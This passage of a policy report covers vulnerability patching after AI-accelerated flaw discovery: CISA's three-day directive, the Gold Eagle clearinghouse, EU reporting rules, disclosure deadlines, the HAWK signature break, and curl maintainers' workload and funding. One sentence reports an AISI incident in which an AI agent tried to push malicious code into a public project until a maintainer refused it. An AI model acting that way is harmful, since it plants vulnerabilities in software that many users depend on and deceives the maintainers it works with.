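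Organisations were slow to install patches even before the surge. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that the median time to fix flaws in edge devices, such as the gateways staff use to connect from home, was 32 days. According to Tenable, which sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, the 2026 edition found that organisations fully fixed a smaller share of the flaws Verizon tracked in 2025 than the year before, when they fixed 38%.

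On 21 October 2026, the developers of Node.js, a program that runs many web servers, released a fix for a mistake in how it unpacks compressed data. Malformed input could overwrite memory and might let an attacker run code on the server. Rojas (2026), in *CISA sets November 10 deadline for high-severity Node.js flaw*, reported on 6 November that attackers were exploiting the flaw. Federal agencies had until 10 November, 20 days after the fix came out, to address it.

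Later that month, CISA gave agencies until 24 November to address flaws in Cisco BroadWorks and Openwave products. The Hacker News' *Cisco BroadWorks and Openwave Flaws Actively Exploited Despite Available Patches* (2026) reports that attackers were exploiting these flaws too, although patches existed. Better discovery of flaws or faster patch development would not have helped the victims in such cases.

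### CISA's three-day rule

Section 2(c) of Executive Order 14409 gave CISA 30 days to issue *binding operational directives*, which civilian federal agencies must obey by law. CISA took eight. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), dated 10 June, argues that attackers' use of AI may leave defenders less time between a patch and its exploitation. The directive bases the deadline for each flaw on four questions:

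- Can outsiders reach the affected system from the internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total or only partial control of the system?

CISA publishes its answers to the last three questions for every CVE identifier. An agency therefore has to determine only which of its own systems are exposed, which saves a lot of work when tens of thousands of flaws appear each year. It still needs an accurate list of its systems, including any servers that have been forgotten.

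*美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026) reports that CISA's new rules require US agencies to patch vulnerabilities within 3 days, 14 days, 60 days or by the next system upgrade, depending on the risk. The three-day limit applies, for example, to an exposed system with a known exploited flaw if an attacker can automate the attack or take total control. Weekends count toward the deadlines. An agency that cannot patch in time may switch the system off or disconnect it from the internet. Under the old rules, agencies usually had 14 to 21 days to patch exploited flaws.

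When a flaw meets all four criteria, agencies must also carry out a "forensic triage" to see whether anyone has already broken in, CyberScoop reports. This check matters because patching the flaw does not remove an intruder.

The directive also lets agencies put off minor flaws. CISA has accepted that agencies cannot fix everything quickly and has tried to get them to fix the right flaws first. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" at a security conference in August.

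A weakness of the approach is that it depends on the KEV catalogue, which lists a flaw only after attackers have used it and someone has noticed. The shortest deadlines therefore often start after the first victims have been attacked. This delay mattered less when exploits took weeks to write. CISA could reduce the problem by also applying the three-day limit to exposed flaws for which attacks could easily be automated, before any attack is known, but agencies would then have many more emergencies to handle.

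Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to meet the new time limits, so it is too early to judge compliance. CISA was already setting short deadlines before then. Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reported on Tuesday 27 October that agencies had until that Thursday to fix exploited flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The earlier directive on exploited flaws required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise those that missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Without penalties, a three-day limit may become a target that only the best-staffed agencies meet.

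The directive does not bind private companies, though CISA encourages them to follow it. However, FedRAMP (2026) made matching rules on detecting and handling vulnerabilities mandatory for the government's cloud providers from 7 December. Wiley Rein notes that New York's financial regulator has told the firms it supervises to consider whether they need to fix flaws faster.

### When the patch causes the damage

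Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. However, the director of national intelligence blamed the NSA outage on the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

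This is one official's explanation for one outage, and the cluster as a whole contains little about patching. But faulty updates are a known cause of outages. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, although it was an update to security software and did not repair a flaw. An organisation that installs more updates and tests each one less should expect more failures of this kind.

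CISA's three-day rule cannot have required the NSA's patching, because binding operational directives do not cover national security systems. Sections 2(a) and 2(b) of Executive Order 14409 gave the responsible officials 30 days to prioritise the defence of those systems, but set no deadline for fixing individual flaws.

An organisation can decide whether to test an update before installing it by comparing the expected costs. Suppose a break-in would cost $5 million and an exposed server has a 0.5% chance of suffering one on each day it stays unpatched. Each day of delay then costs about $25,000 on average. Suppose the update also has a 2% chance of causing a $500,000 outage, and three days of testing would lower this to 0.5%. Testing saves $7,500 in expected outage costs but adds about $75,000 in expected break-in costs, so the organisation should install the update at once.

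For an internal machine that outsiders can't reach, the daily chance of a break-in might be 0.01%. Three days of delay would then add about $1,500 in expected losses, so testing the patch first is the better choice. The example supports CISA's decision to base deadlines partly on exposure. It also shows why a hospital might reasonably patch a scanner more slowly than its website, since an outage could harm patients and the scanner need not be on the internet.

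Organisations can avoid part of this choice by installing an update on a few machines first and continuing only if those machines keep working. This may take hours instead of days. It works poorly when a system has only one machine of its kind, as in many factories and small utilities.

### Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse

CISA's directive tells agencies which flaws to fix first. Section 2(d) of the order covers reports of flaws. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse in voluntary cooperation with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse would coordinate scanning for flaws, confirm the findings, and help set priorities for fixing them and distributing patches. The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA.

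The administration announced the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, and said it was already operating. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, it is housed in the Treasury and open-source software providers are taking part. The White House announcement (2026) named no industry members. In *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), SC Media expected Anthropic to join and noted that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix anything.

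Gold Eagle is a software tool attached to VINCE. Automated systems and AI sort the incoming reports, remove duplicates and rank the rest. CERT/CC's analysts then decide which reports to raise with developers. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports that CISA has said Gold Eagle adds to private disclosure programmes and does not replace them.

Removing duplicate reports could shorten waits. In the queue example, cutting weekly reports from 300 to 240 reduced the wait from 13 weeks to about five. AI makes duplicates more likely because several organisations may run the same model on the same code. Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist who heads Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse that checked findings, merged duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected would have "real value if it is executed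 well".

However, Gold Eagle can merge only the reports it receives. As Moussouris also pointed out, researchers around the world will keep scanning what they like and reporting flaws directly to developers. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security company Chainguard, expected people to use Gold Eagle when a flaw needs national coordination, rather than report to it first. That may be the right role for it, since a flaw in one company's accounting software does not need the Treasury's involvement.

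Staffing is a more serious problem. Moussouris said CERT/CC could not afford enough analysts to run a programme of this size, and Cybersecurity Dive warns that reports could wait for weeks or months. If so, reports would wait in Gold Eagle's queue before they reached the developers' own.

Experts also objected to the Treasury's leading role. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, which is a reason to involve the department, but it has neither CISA's experience of coordinating disclosure nor CERT/CC's long relationships with researchers. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding security company Corridor, would rather restore CISA's staff and partnerships, and said that the private sector was already doing the work well. IBM and Red Hat have set up a hub called Lightwell, the Linux Foundation one called Akrites and Chainguard one called Athena. (Chainguard therefore has its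 own stake in how much the government takes on.)

Companies may also hesitate to report flaws. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) cites a lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting its flaws. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share certain security information, but Wiley Rein advised clients in September to check whether it fully covers what they do with Gold Eagle. The law was also due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it. Congress could encourage companies to take part by making clear that a good-faith report cannot be used to punish the sender, while keeping companies liable for ignoring known flaws.

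The government has not announced how many flaws have been fixed through Gold Eagle. Moussouris urged it to record a baseline at the start, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped". The time from report to installed patch, compared with that for similar flaws that did not pass through Gold Eagle, would be a much better measure than the number of reports received, because AI will raise that number anyway.

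### The EU's database and reporting platform

The EU relies more on legal duties. The NIS2 Directive, its main cybersecurity law for 18 critical sectors, requires each member state to name a national response team as coordinator for vulnerability disclosure. A researcher can go to this team when a developer does not answer, much as an American researcher can go to CERT/CC. NIS2 also required ENISA to build the European Union Vulnerability Database, which opened in May 2025. The database gathers information on publicly known flaws, including whether attackers are using them. It also gives Europe an alternative if the American databases falter. The CVE programme nearly lost its funding in April 2025.

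The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software sold in the EU, adds a duty to report. Under Article 14, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must act within three time limits:

| Time limit | What the manufacturer must send |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after learning of the exploitation | An early warning |
| 72 hours after learning of it | General information on the product, the flaw and any remedies |
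| 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | A final report |

The manufacturer files these through ENISA's Single Reporting Platform, which passes them to the national coordinator and to ENISA. The Act set 11 September 2026 as the start of this duty, which also covers products already on the market. Most of the Act, including its fines, applies only from 11 December 2027, so for the first 15 months the duty depends largely on companies' willingness to comply. It is unclear how many reports the platform has received.

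These deadlines are for telling the authorities. They do not require a manufacturer to publish the flaw, and they do not cover the thousands of flaws that AI finds before any attacker does. The platform will probably receive far fewer reports than Gold Eagle aims for, but each will concern an attack that is already happening, so officials could prevent more harm per report if they warn other users quickly.

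Under the European Commission's July Action Plan, ENISA should adapt the database and the platform to AI-assisted discovery and work with member states to link them better to national and global databases. Member states should also update their NIS2 disclosure policies to address exploitation with AI, and their cooperation group should revise its disclosure guidance. The EU should review whether the international standards behind these policies still suit current threats. The plan does not address how long disclosure deadlines should be, the part of these policies that AI affects most directly.

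The Commission calls applying patches a greater challenge than disclosing flaws or releasing fixes. It plans an EU Grand Challenge, a competition to develop an AI system that helps security teams throughout remediation. In the queue example, such a system would raise the number of fixes per week, which would help more than adding another scanner. The Commission also encourages member states to use the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private security firms on call for large incidents, to scan for flaws and recommend patches between such incidents.

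### One store of unpatched flaws

Gold Eagle and the European platform both collect details of flaws that may have no fix yet. Moussouris calls such a collection "a juicy target", because a thief could steal from one place what would otherwise require breaking into more than a thousand projects and companies.

The number of reports a clearinghouse holds depends on how long it keeps them. A clearinghouse that receives 300 reports a week holds about 300 at any time if it deletes each one after a week, but about 3,900 if it keeps each until a fix exists 13 weeks later. Slow repair therefore increases the damage from a theft as well as the danger from each flaw. A clearinghouse could limit the damage from a theft by sending the technical details straight to the developer and keeping only enough information to recognise duplicates.

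The Treasury's security record gives some cause for concern. Greig (2026) reports in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* that the department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network took systems offline in November 2026 after an intrusion. He also recalls accusations that Chinese state-backed groups breached the department in 2024 and 2025. The article does not link the November intrusion to Gold Eagle. Gold Eagle's reports go through VINCE, which Carnegie Mellon runs, so the university's security matters at least as much as the Treasury's.

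A government might also use the flaws itself. The NSA advises on the clearinghouse and also breaks into foreign systems, and knowing about an unpatched flaw helps with both jobs. Through an internal procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, US officials decide whether to disclose a flaw the government has found or keep it for intelligence work. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an NSA exploit for Windows, and attackers used it in the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the outbreak, so slow installation also contributed to the damage.

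Europeans had a similar argument while the Cyber Resilience Act was a draft. In 2023 dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the 24-hour rule, warning that governments could misuse the reports for surveillance and that attackers could steal them. The final Act lets the national coordinator delay passing on a report for security reasons, and it doesn't require the early warning to include instructions for exploiting the flaw. These changes protect against theft more than misuse, because the national authority that receives the report may have close ties to an intelligence service.

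The obvious safeguard for Gold Eagle is a published rule that no agency may use a reported flaw for offence or delay its repair. The White House's announcement contains no such rule. Outsiders would struggle to verify compliance, but companies would have a commitment to cite, and an inspector general could check the access records. Without the rule, foreign developers in particular have good reason to withhold reports from an American clearinghouse.

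### Should disclosure deadlines be shorter?

Keeping a flaw private protects users only until attackers find it themselves. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw in any month. Over a 90-day deadline, their chance of finding it is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. If AI raises the monthly chance to 20%, the figure becomes 49%, and the developer can no longer count on attackers missing the flaw for three months. This is the main argument for shorter deadlines. Developers with large paid teams could probably meet them, and some will not hurry without pressure.

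But attackers will almost certainly learn of an unpatched flaw once it is published, and with AI they may have an exploit the same day. A shorter deadline therefore helps only if it leads to an earlier fix. A company that fixes a flaw on day 40 instead of day 80 halves the time its customers are exposed. A volunteer project with a 13-week queue can't move that quickly, and under a 45-day deadline its flaws would become public before anyone on the project had looked at them.

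A single deadline for everybody is therefore a poor fit for the new conditions. Finders could give well-staffed companies 45 days to fix serious flaws and give volunteers longer, provided the volunteers confirm that they have received the report and are working on it. Finders could also limit how many reports they send at once, or supply a tested fix with each. An AI company that sends a small project 200 reports in a week has helped cause the delay and should not blame the project for missing the deadline.

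Project Zero withholds the details of a vulnerability for an extra 30 days after a patch, to give users time to install it. This relies on attackers learning little from the patch itself, but with AI they can quickly work backwards from it to an exploit. Withholding the details still makes attackers do that work, but it now gives users much less time. Developers can help more by releasing fixes on dates announced in advance, so that staff are ready to install them.

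### HAWK, a flaw that no patch could cure

Deadlines are based on the assumption that the developer can eventually write a fix. In July 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a weakness in HAWK, a method for creating *digital signatures*, which prove who sent a message or issued a software update. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

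The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, which reduces the work needed to break them by far more than half. If breaking a key takes 2¹²⁸ steps, breaking one with half that strength takes 2⁶⁴. An attacker who could carry out 10¹⁵ steps a second would need about ten million billion years for the first and about five hours for the second.

The weakness was in HAWK's mathematics, so every correct implementation shared it and no change to the code could remove it. Larger keys might have restored the lost strength, but they would have made the scheme somewhat slower and less compact. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so it did not need replacing, and publishing the weakness immediately put no users at risk.

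A similar discovery in a widely used scheme would be far harder to handle. Phones, bank cards, cars and the systems that deliver software updates all check signatures, and some of these devices cannot switch to another method without new hardware. A patch for the signature software would not help, and attackers might be able to forge the signatures that computers use to check that an update is genuine. In 2022, the US government set a target of 2035 for its move to quantum-resistant methods, and a 90-day deadline is far too short for work on that scale.

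Governments can prepare by requiring new products to support more than one signature scheme, so that owners can switch when one is broken. They could also agree in advance who should be told first about a broken scheme. CVE identifiers and severity scores are little help in deciding this, because they describe flaws in particular products, while a broken scheme affects every product that uses it. The finder could warn users to switch without explaining the attack, but others would then know where to look, and repeating the search might cost them no more than the $100,000 spent on the HAWK attack.

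## Securing open-source software

Most flaws can be fixed by changing a few lines of code, and few force users to replace a whole signature scheme, but somebody has to write the fix. Microsoft has paying customers and employs engineers to fix flaws in Windows. A flaw in a free library may affect as many machines, yet the library's maintainers often have no contract with anyone who uses it.

Thousands of products can contain the same open-source component, so a neglected flaw in it exposes all their users, and a single repair can protect them. Companies that use the component get the repair whether or not they helped pay for it, so each has a reason to let the others pay.

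### From a maintainer to a hospital

The program curl transfers data, and other programs do the same through its library, libcurl. Daniel Stenberg founded the project almost thirty years ago and works on it full-time. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion, in phones, cars, televisions, printers and online services. Seven maintainers handled the project's security reports in September 2025, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025).

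Suppose that a bedside monitor uses libcurl to send a patient's readings to the hospital's records system, and that a researcher reports a flaw in the library. The repair then reaches the monitor in stages:

1. The curl team checks the report, works out which versions have the flaw, writes a patch and publishes a new version with an advisory.
2. The developers of the Linux system inside the monitor add the new version to their own update.
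3. The monitor's manufacturer builds that update into the device's software, tests it and releases it.
4. Hospital technicians install it when they can take the monitors out of use.

If the last three stages take one, eight and six weeks, the monitor stays vulnerable for 15 weeks after the maintainers have finished. An electricity company with libcurl in the equipment that collects readings from its substations would face a similar wait.

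The hospital has a contract with the manufacturer, but the manufacturer probably has none with the curl project. As Stenberg (2026) explains in *ignore the slop*, open-source projects typically give no guarantees, so no law forces them to fix flaws. The curl maintainers have a reputation to protect, and a few of them sell support contracts that include secure releases. Many smaller projects have no paying customers.

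The manufacturer may not know that the monitor contains libcurl. Black Duck's *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026) reports that the developers of a typical product did not choose 64% of its open-source components, which were included because other components depend on them.

### Checking the Action Plan's figures

To justify starting with open source, the European Commission says in its July Action Plan that "98% of the total codebase contains open source", and that about 80% of codebases in critical infrastructure industries have a high- or critical-risk vulnerability. Both figures come from Black Duck, which sells tools for finding such vulnerabilities.

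The 98% figure is the share of codebases that contain at least one open-source component, not the share of all code that is open source, although the Commission's wording might suggest the latter. Black Duck examined 947 commercial codebases that companies had submitted for audit between November 2024 and October 2025, often because of a merger or a legal requirement. These codebases are not a random sample, and 415 of them came from business software companies. A more representative sample would probably still give a figure close to 100%.

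The 80% figure is slightly too low for the industries the Commission lists. Black Duck found serious flaws in 89% of codebases in energy, 88% in both healthcare and manufacturing, 87% in transport and aerospace, and 80% in internet infrastructure. The simple average is 86%. Black Duck counts a codebase if it has even one serious flaw, including one that attackers cannot reach in that product.

Black Duck's figures on old components matter more for policy. In 92% of the codebases, at least one component was four or more years out of date. Between 25% and 28% contained particular flaws in jQuery, a library for web pages, that its maintainers had patched years earlier. Paying jQuery's maintainers more would not fix these codebases, because the developers of each product have to install the new version. However, 93% of codebases had a component with no development in the past two years. Some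 of those components may be finished, but others may have nobody left to read a vulnerability report.

### What maintainers say about AI-generated reports

According to *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2025), curl received twelve reports through HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, in one week of December 2025 and confirmed none of them. Several were AI-generated nonsense. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an example in which the supposedly faulty function did not exist and the reported crash never happened. The project stopped paying rewards for reports on 1 February 2026. AI was already useful when used more carefully, however. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a talk that month in which Stenberg said AI tools sometimes found flaws that other tools had missed.

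*High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a period, beginning in March, when the security reports sent to curl became both better and more frequent. By May curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on them, and he worried about his teammates' health. Around the third weekend of October, curl received about ten reports a day for several days (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 24 October 2026). Invented reports had practically disappeared by then, although every one of the hundreds of reports received in the preceding months had involved AI.

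daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of Stenberg's April post, mentions an informal poll in which people from the Linux kernel, Firefox, git and Django projects described similar changes. Such a poll cannot show how large the increase was elsewhere. Official counts can also mislead. Black Duck notes that CVE entries for the Linux kernel rose from 290 in 2023 to over 3,500 in 2024 because the kernel's developers had started assigning the identifiers themselves.

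The most detailed public record of what good AI reports are worth to a project comes from Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. In late October curl joined OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans open-source projects for flaws. On 5 November a single email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
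| Ordinary bug with no security effect | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner found something worth fixing in 41 of 45 cases, which is impressive for code that people have examined for decades. But only 11% of the findings were vulnerabilities. Many came with suggested patches, and a few of these were almost exactly right. More often, a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. One finding was completely wrong, and making the change it suggested would have created the flaw it described. Eleven bugs were still open thirteen days after the email. Stenberg wrote that the curl project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

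Linux kernel developers have published guidance on using AI to find bugs. A commenter on *The pressure*, who identified themselves as one of the people behind the guidance, said that AI reports put pressure on readers by listing catastrophic consequences that depend on four or five levels of conditions. The commenter suggested asking people who report bugs to write a short summary, leave out conjecture and always include a proposed patch.

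The curl project now asks reporters to write briefly "in your own human voice" (*Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*). After a steep rise in AI-assisted contributions of uneven quality, it also cut the limit on open proposed code changes to two per contributor. Since 26 October, it has handled flaws of low and medium severity in public from the start. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) attributes this change entirely to the large number of reports. He accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws, but hopes outsiders will share the work. This seems reasonable for minor flaws, but it means that a shortage of maintainers has already weakened coordinated disclosure.

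### Whether AI saves maintainers time

AI companies often present generated patches as relief for maintainers. Stenberg's October talk gives a reason for doubt. Assessing a report takes the curl team hours to days, and once they have confirmed a problem, the fix is usually quick. A perfect patch therefore saves only the shorter part of the work. The weekly workload is roughly

H = n × (a + p × f)

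where *H* is the maintainers' hours, *n* the number of reports, *a* the hours needed to assess each one, *p* the share that need a fix, and *f* the hours needed to write or review that fix. Suppose a project gets 20 reports a week, each takes four hours to assess, and half need a fix that takes two hours.

| Situation | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| 20 reports without patches | 100 |
| Every report includes a patch that takes half an hour to review | 85 |
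| The same patches, but AI doubles the number of reports | 170 |
| Doubled reports with patches, and assessment takes two hours instead of four | 90 |

The patches save 15% at first, but the extra reports then take up far more than the patches saved. The project benefits overall only once assessment also gets faster. *Reproducers*, short programs that trigger the flaw, could speed up assessment. They used to be one of the hardest parts of a report to produce, but AI reports now usually include them. Finders could also use AI and their own experts to remove ordinary bugs and duplicates before sending reports.

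AI has a clearer benefit when maintainers run it themselves. The curl team uses AI tools to analyse its code and review proposed changes. If the team catches a mistake before release, nobody has to publish an advisory, assign a CVE identifier or update hospital systems. Stenberg (2026) points out in *a CVE dispute* that each curl CVE creates work for security teams all over the world, so catching mistakes early also helps people well beyond the project.

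Open-source projects cannot safely save time by dropping human review. The backwards finding from OSS Scanner would have added a vulnerability to billions of devices if a maintainer had accepted it without checking. In AISI's July incident, only a maintainer's refusal kept an agent's malicious code out of a public project.

### Competitions to automate repair

The best-known public attempt to automate both finding and patching software flaws is the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2023 to August 2025. Teams built systems that had to work without human help. The organisers planted flaws in copies of widely used open-source programs. A system earned points by proving that a flaw existed and by writing a patch that removed it without breaking the program.

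DARPA reported that the seven systems in the final together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, or 80%. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. The average cost was about $152 a task.

These results predate the models of 2026, which would surely do better. However, the $152 does not include a maintainer's time, and four hours of assessment at $75 an hour would cost about twice as much. The competition's automatic tests also could not check everything a maintainer cares about, such as whether a patch fits the program's design and will still be understandable in five years.

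Section 2(e) of Executive Order 14409 gave the White House budget office 30 days to determine whether existing grant programmes had money for applicants developing "advanced AI vulnerability detection". The clause does not mention repair or maintainers, though the order's clearinghouse does cover the distribution of patches. The experience of curl suggests that more detection is the help maintainers need least. It is unclear whether any grants followed.

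The European Commission argues that AI finds vulnerabilities faster than it helps to fix them, which gives attackers a structural advantage. Through a planned EU Grand Challenge, the Commission, ENISA and the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre want companies, researchers, infrastructure operators and open-source communities to develop an AI system that helps fix vulnerabilities. The organisers would test promising systems in realistic working conditions and then make them available across Europe.

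DARPA's competing systems had to work without human help, whereas the European system is meant to work alongside people, which matches how open-source projects operate. The European goal is also harder to score. DARPA's organisers could check results against flaws they had planted, but a contest can't plant real-world constraints such as a hospital's maintenance schedule. The European organisers could measure how many hours maintainers spend on each accepted fix, with and without the system. Rewarding the number of patches would encourage the kind of flood that the curl project is trying to slow.

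### The Critical Open Source Resilience Campaign

The Commission does not want to wait for the winner of a competition. Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, described the Critical Open Source Resilience Campaign as a way to help maintainers fix the most critical flaws in key projects. ENISA is to run it with the Commission, member states and open-source communities. It has three parts:

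- **Mapping.** ENISA draws up a preliminary list of open-source components that matter to critical infrastructure, using agreed criteria.
- **Sponsorship.** Projects on the list get partners who volunteer to support their maintenance and security. A sponsor could be a member state, an infrastructure operator, a manufacturer or an EU body such as CERT-EU, and could lend skilled staff or provide AI models and tools.
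- **AI services.** ENISA builds a catalogue of AI-powered services that help maintainers patch and repair vulnerabilities.

Member states can also have the EU Cybersecurity Reserve scan the open-source components in their critical infrastructure. The Commission promised a first pilot for the last quarter of 2026 and would expand the scanning campaign if the pilot worked. It is unclear whether the pilot had begun by early December.

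Mapping will be difficult. Manufacturers are supposed to list a product's components in a *software bill of materials*, but CyberMaterial, citing research by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), reports that only 32% produce one for every product. Black Duck could not find 16% of open-source components through the usual automated methods, partly because developers had copied code directly into their products. A preliminary list will therefore favour well-known, well-documented projects and may omit obscure libraries with a single overworked maintainer.

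The choice of sponsor also needs care. In 2024 an engineer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool. A helpful contributor had hidden it there after spending more than two years winning the maintainer's trust. A scheme that brings strangers to overworked maintainers could give an attacker a similar opportunity. ENISA can check sponsors' identities, but maintainers should keep the final say over every change.

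Lending a project an engineer would probably help more than lending it a model. In the workload example, an engineer who did half of the assessment would save 40 hours a week, while free patches would save 15. But the maintainer would first have to teach the engineer the code, so the project might lose more time than it saved if the sponsor withdrew after a three-month pilot.

### The Open Source Maintenance Instrument

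The campaign's results are meant to shape a longer-term scheme, the Open Source Maintenance Instrument, which the European Commission proposed in June 2026 as part of its open-source strategy. The instrument would support the maintenance and security of essential components. It would also give Europe the ability to *fork* a project, which means copying its code and developing it separately. That could rescue a component whose maintainers have stopped work, or one that a foreign government has cut off access to. But a fork needs its own maintainers, and it splits the people who understand the code between two versions.

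The Commission admits that the €800 million it has allocated to open source under the current EU budget lacked a strategic focus on keeping projects going long term. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which had asked for a European fund for ongoing maintenance, sees the new instrument as an answer to that request.

The amount of money is uncertain. FSFE's *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026) reports that the EU aims to mobilise €2 billion over seven years to cover all the measures in the strategy. The DropTimes' *EU Open Source Strategy Backs Public Code With Procurement and Maintenance Measures* adds that this is an estimate of the public and private investment needed, not a fund maintainers can apply to.

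Spread evenly, €2 billion comes to about €286 million a year. If the EU paid two maintainers per component €100,000 each a year, supporting 1,000 components would cost €200 million, or 70% of the annual total, leaving little for start-ups, training and the rest of the strategy. Supporting 200 components would cost €40 million. The instrument could therefore substantially help a short list of projects, but not every component that European hospitals and power companies use.

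Critics quoted in Solutions Magazine's *For the first time, open-source software is seen as a lever* call the sum clearly insufficient to replace the proprietary software on which Europe spends €264 billion each year. That objection to the strategy's larger ambitions is fair, but maintaining a library costs far less than replacing Microsoft's products.

The European Commission plans to judge the instrument partly by the share of components on its critical list that receive "active support", according to the annex to *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026). Officials could raise that share by shortening the list or by giving each project a token grant. The time a project takes to fix a serious flaw, measured before and after it gets support, would be harder to manipulate.

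### Stewards and manufacturers under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act puts its main duties on manufacturers that sell products. It places lighter duties on *open-source software stewards*, which are organisations such as foundations that give sustained support to open-source projects intended for commercial use. Volunteers who contribute code to somebody else's project are not stewards, and the Act does not cover software developed outside any commercial activity.

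A steward must write and follow a cybersecurity policy that covers secure development and vulnerability handling. It must also cooperate with the authorities. If it helps develop the software, it must report flaws that attackers are exploiting. It does not have to certify the software as a manufacturer would, and authorities cannot fine it for breaking the Act. These duties begin on 11 December 2027.

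The Commission hopes that this regime will encourage people to set up foundations. A foundation can hold money, sign contracts and find a successor when a maintainer leaves. But the regime only covers projects supported by such an organisation. The curl library, one of the most widely installed in the world, may have no steward because no company owns it and it belongs to no umbrella organisation.

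Manufacturers' duties could matter more to maintainers. From the same date, a manufacturer must exercise due diligence when it builds open-source components into a product. If it finds a flaw in one, it must tell the maintainers, fix the flaw in its own product, and share the code for any fix it writes with them. Participants at a Prague workshop described by OpenSSF (2026) said that some manufacturers hold back fixes because they worry about revealing which components they use. Every other user of the component then stays exposed, and somebody has to write the same fix again.

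Many companies are not ready for the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). CyberMaterial reports that 51% of respondents to OpenSSF's research relied passively on open-source projects for security fixes, and 54% were unclear about the difference between a manufacturer and a steward. OpenSSF's *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness Report* (2026), based on 843 respondents, found that awareness of the Act had stagnated.

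### Sponsorship, public pay or liability

*Sponsorship* can start quickly and needs no new law. Its weakness is that companies benefit whether or not they pay. Suppose 10,000 companies would each gain €500 a year if a library had one more maintainer, who would cost €100,000. The companies would gain €5 million in total, but none would recover the cost by paying alone. Stenberg has asked companies that use curl to buy support contracts, but he expects no significant change. He admits to being somewhat jealous of projects that received enough money to hire staff after disastrous bugs.

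AI companies have another reason to contribute, because their tools generate much of the extra work. But most of OpenAI's $1 billion offer consists of credits for using a model, which do not pay people for the time they spend reading reports.

Public funding does not depend on individual companies' willingness to contribute, so it can support a library that nobody wants to sponsor. But officials have to choose the projects, and budgets change. Solutions Magazine reports that some experts want the EU to make funding conditional on maintenance throughout a project's life. This would protect taxpayers from paying for abandoned code, but it could deter volunteers, who value the freedom to decide what they work on. Contracts that ran for several years and paid for the obligations they imposed could avoid this problem.

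*Liability* would be a poor remedy if it fell on maintainers, because someone who earns nothing from a library would rather stop publishing it than risk a lawsuit. The EU sensibly places the responsibility on manufacturers, which earn money from the product and choose what goes into it. Liability is also the only one of the three remedies that deals directly with the four-year-old components in Black Duck's audits. However, manufacturers might send maintainers long compliance questionnaires, which would add to their work. The Act also gives authorities no way to make anyone pay for a library directly.

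Manufacturer liability looks like the strongest long-term remedy for components inside commercial products, because it gives companies a reason to become sponsors. It will not help with the reports that arrive before December 2027, and it does little for libraries that public bodies use without buying a product. Public money should go to those libraries first. A manufacturer that wants to prepare can already buy a support contract from the maintainers of its components, as Stenberg suggests.

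## Training and hiring the people who do the work

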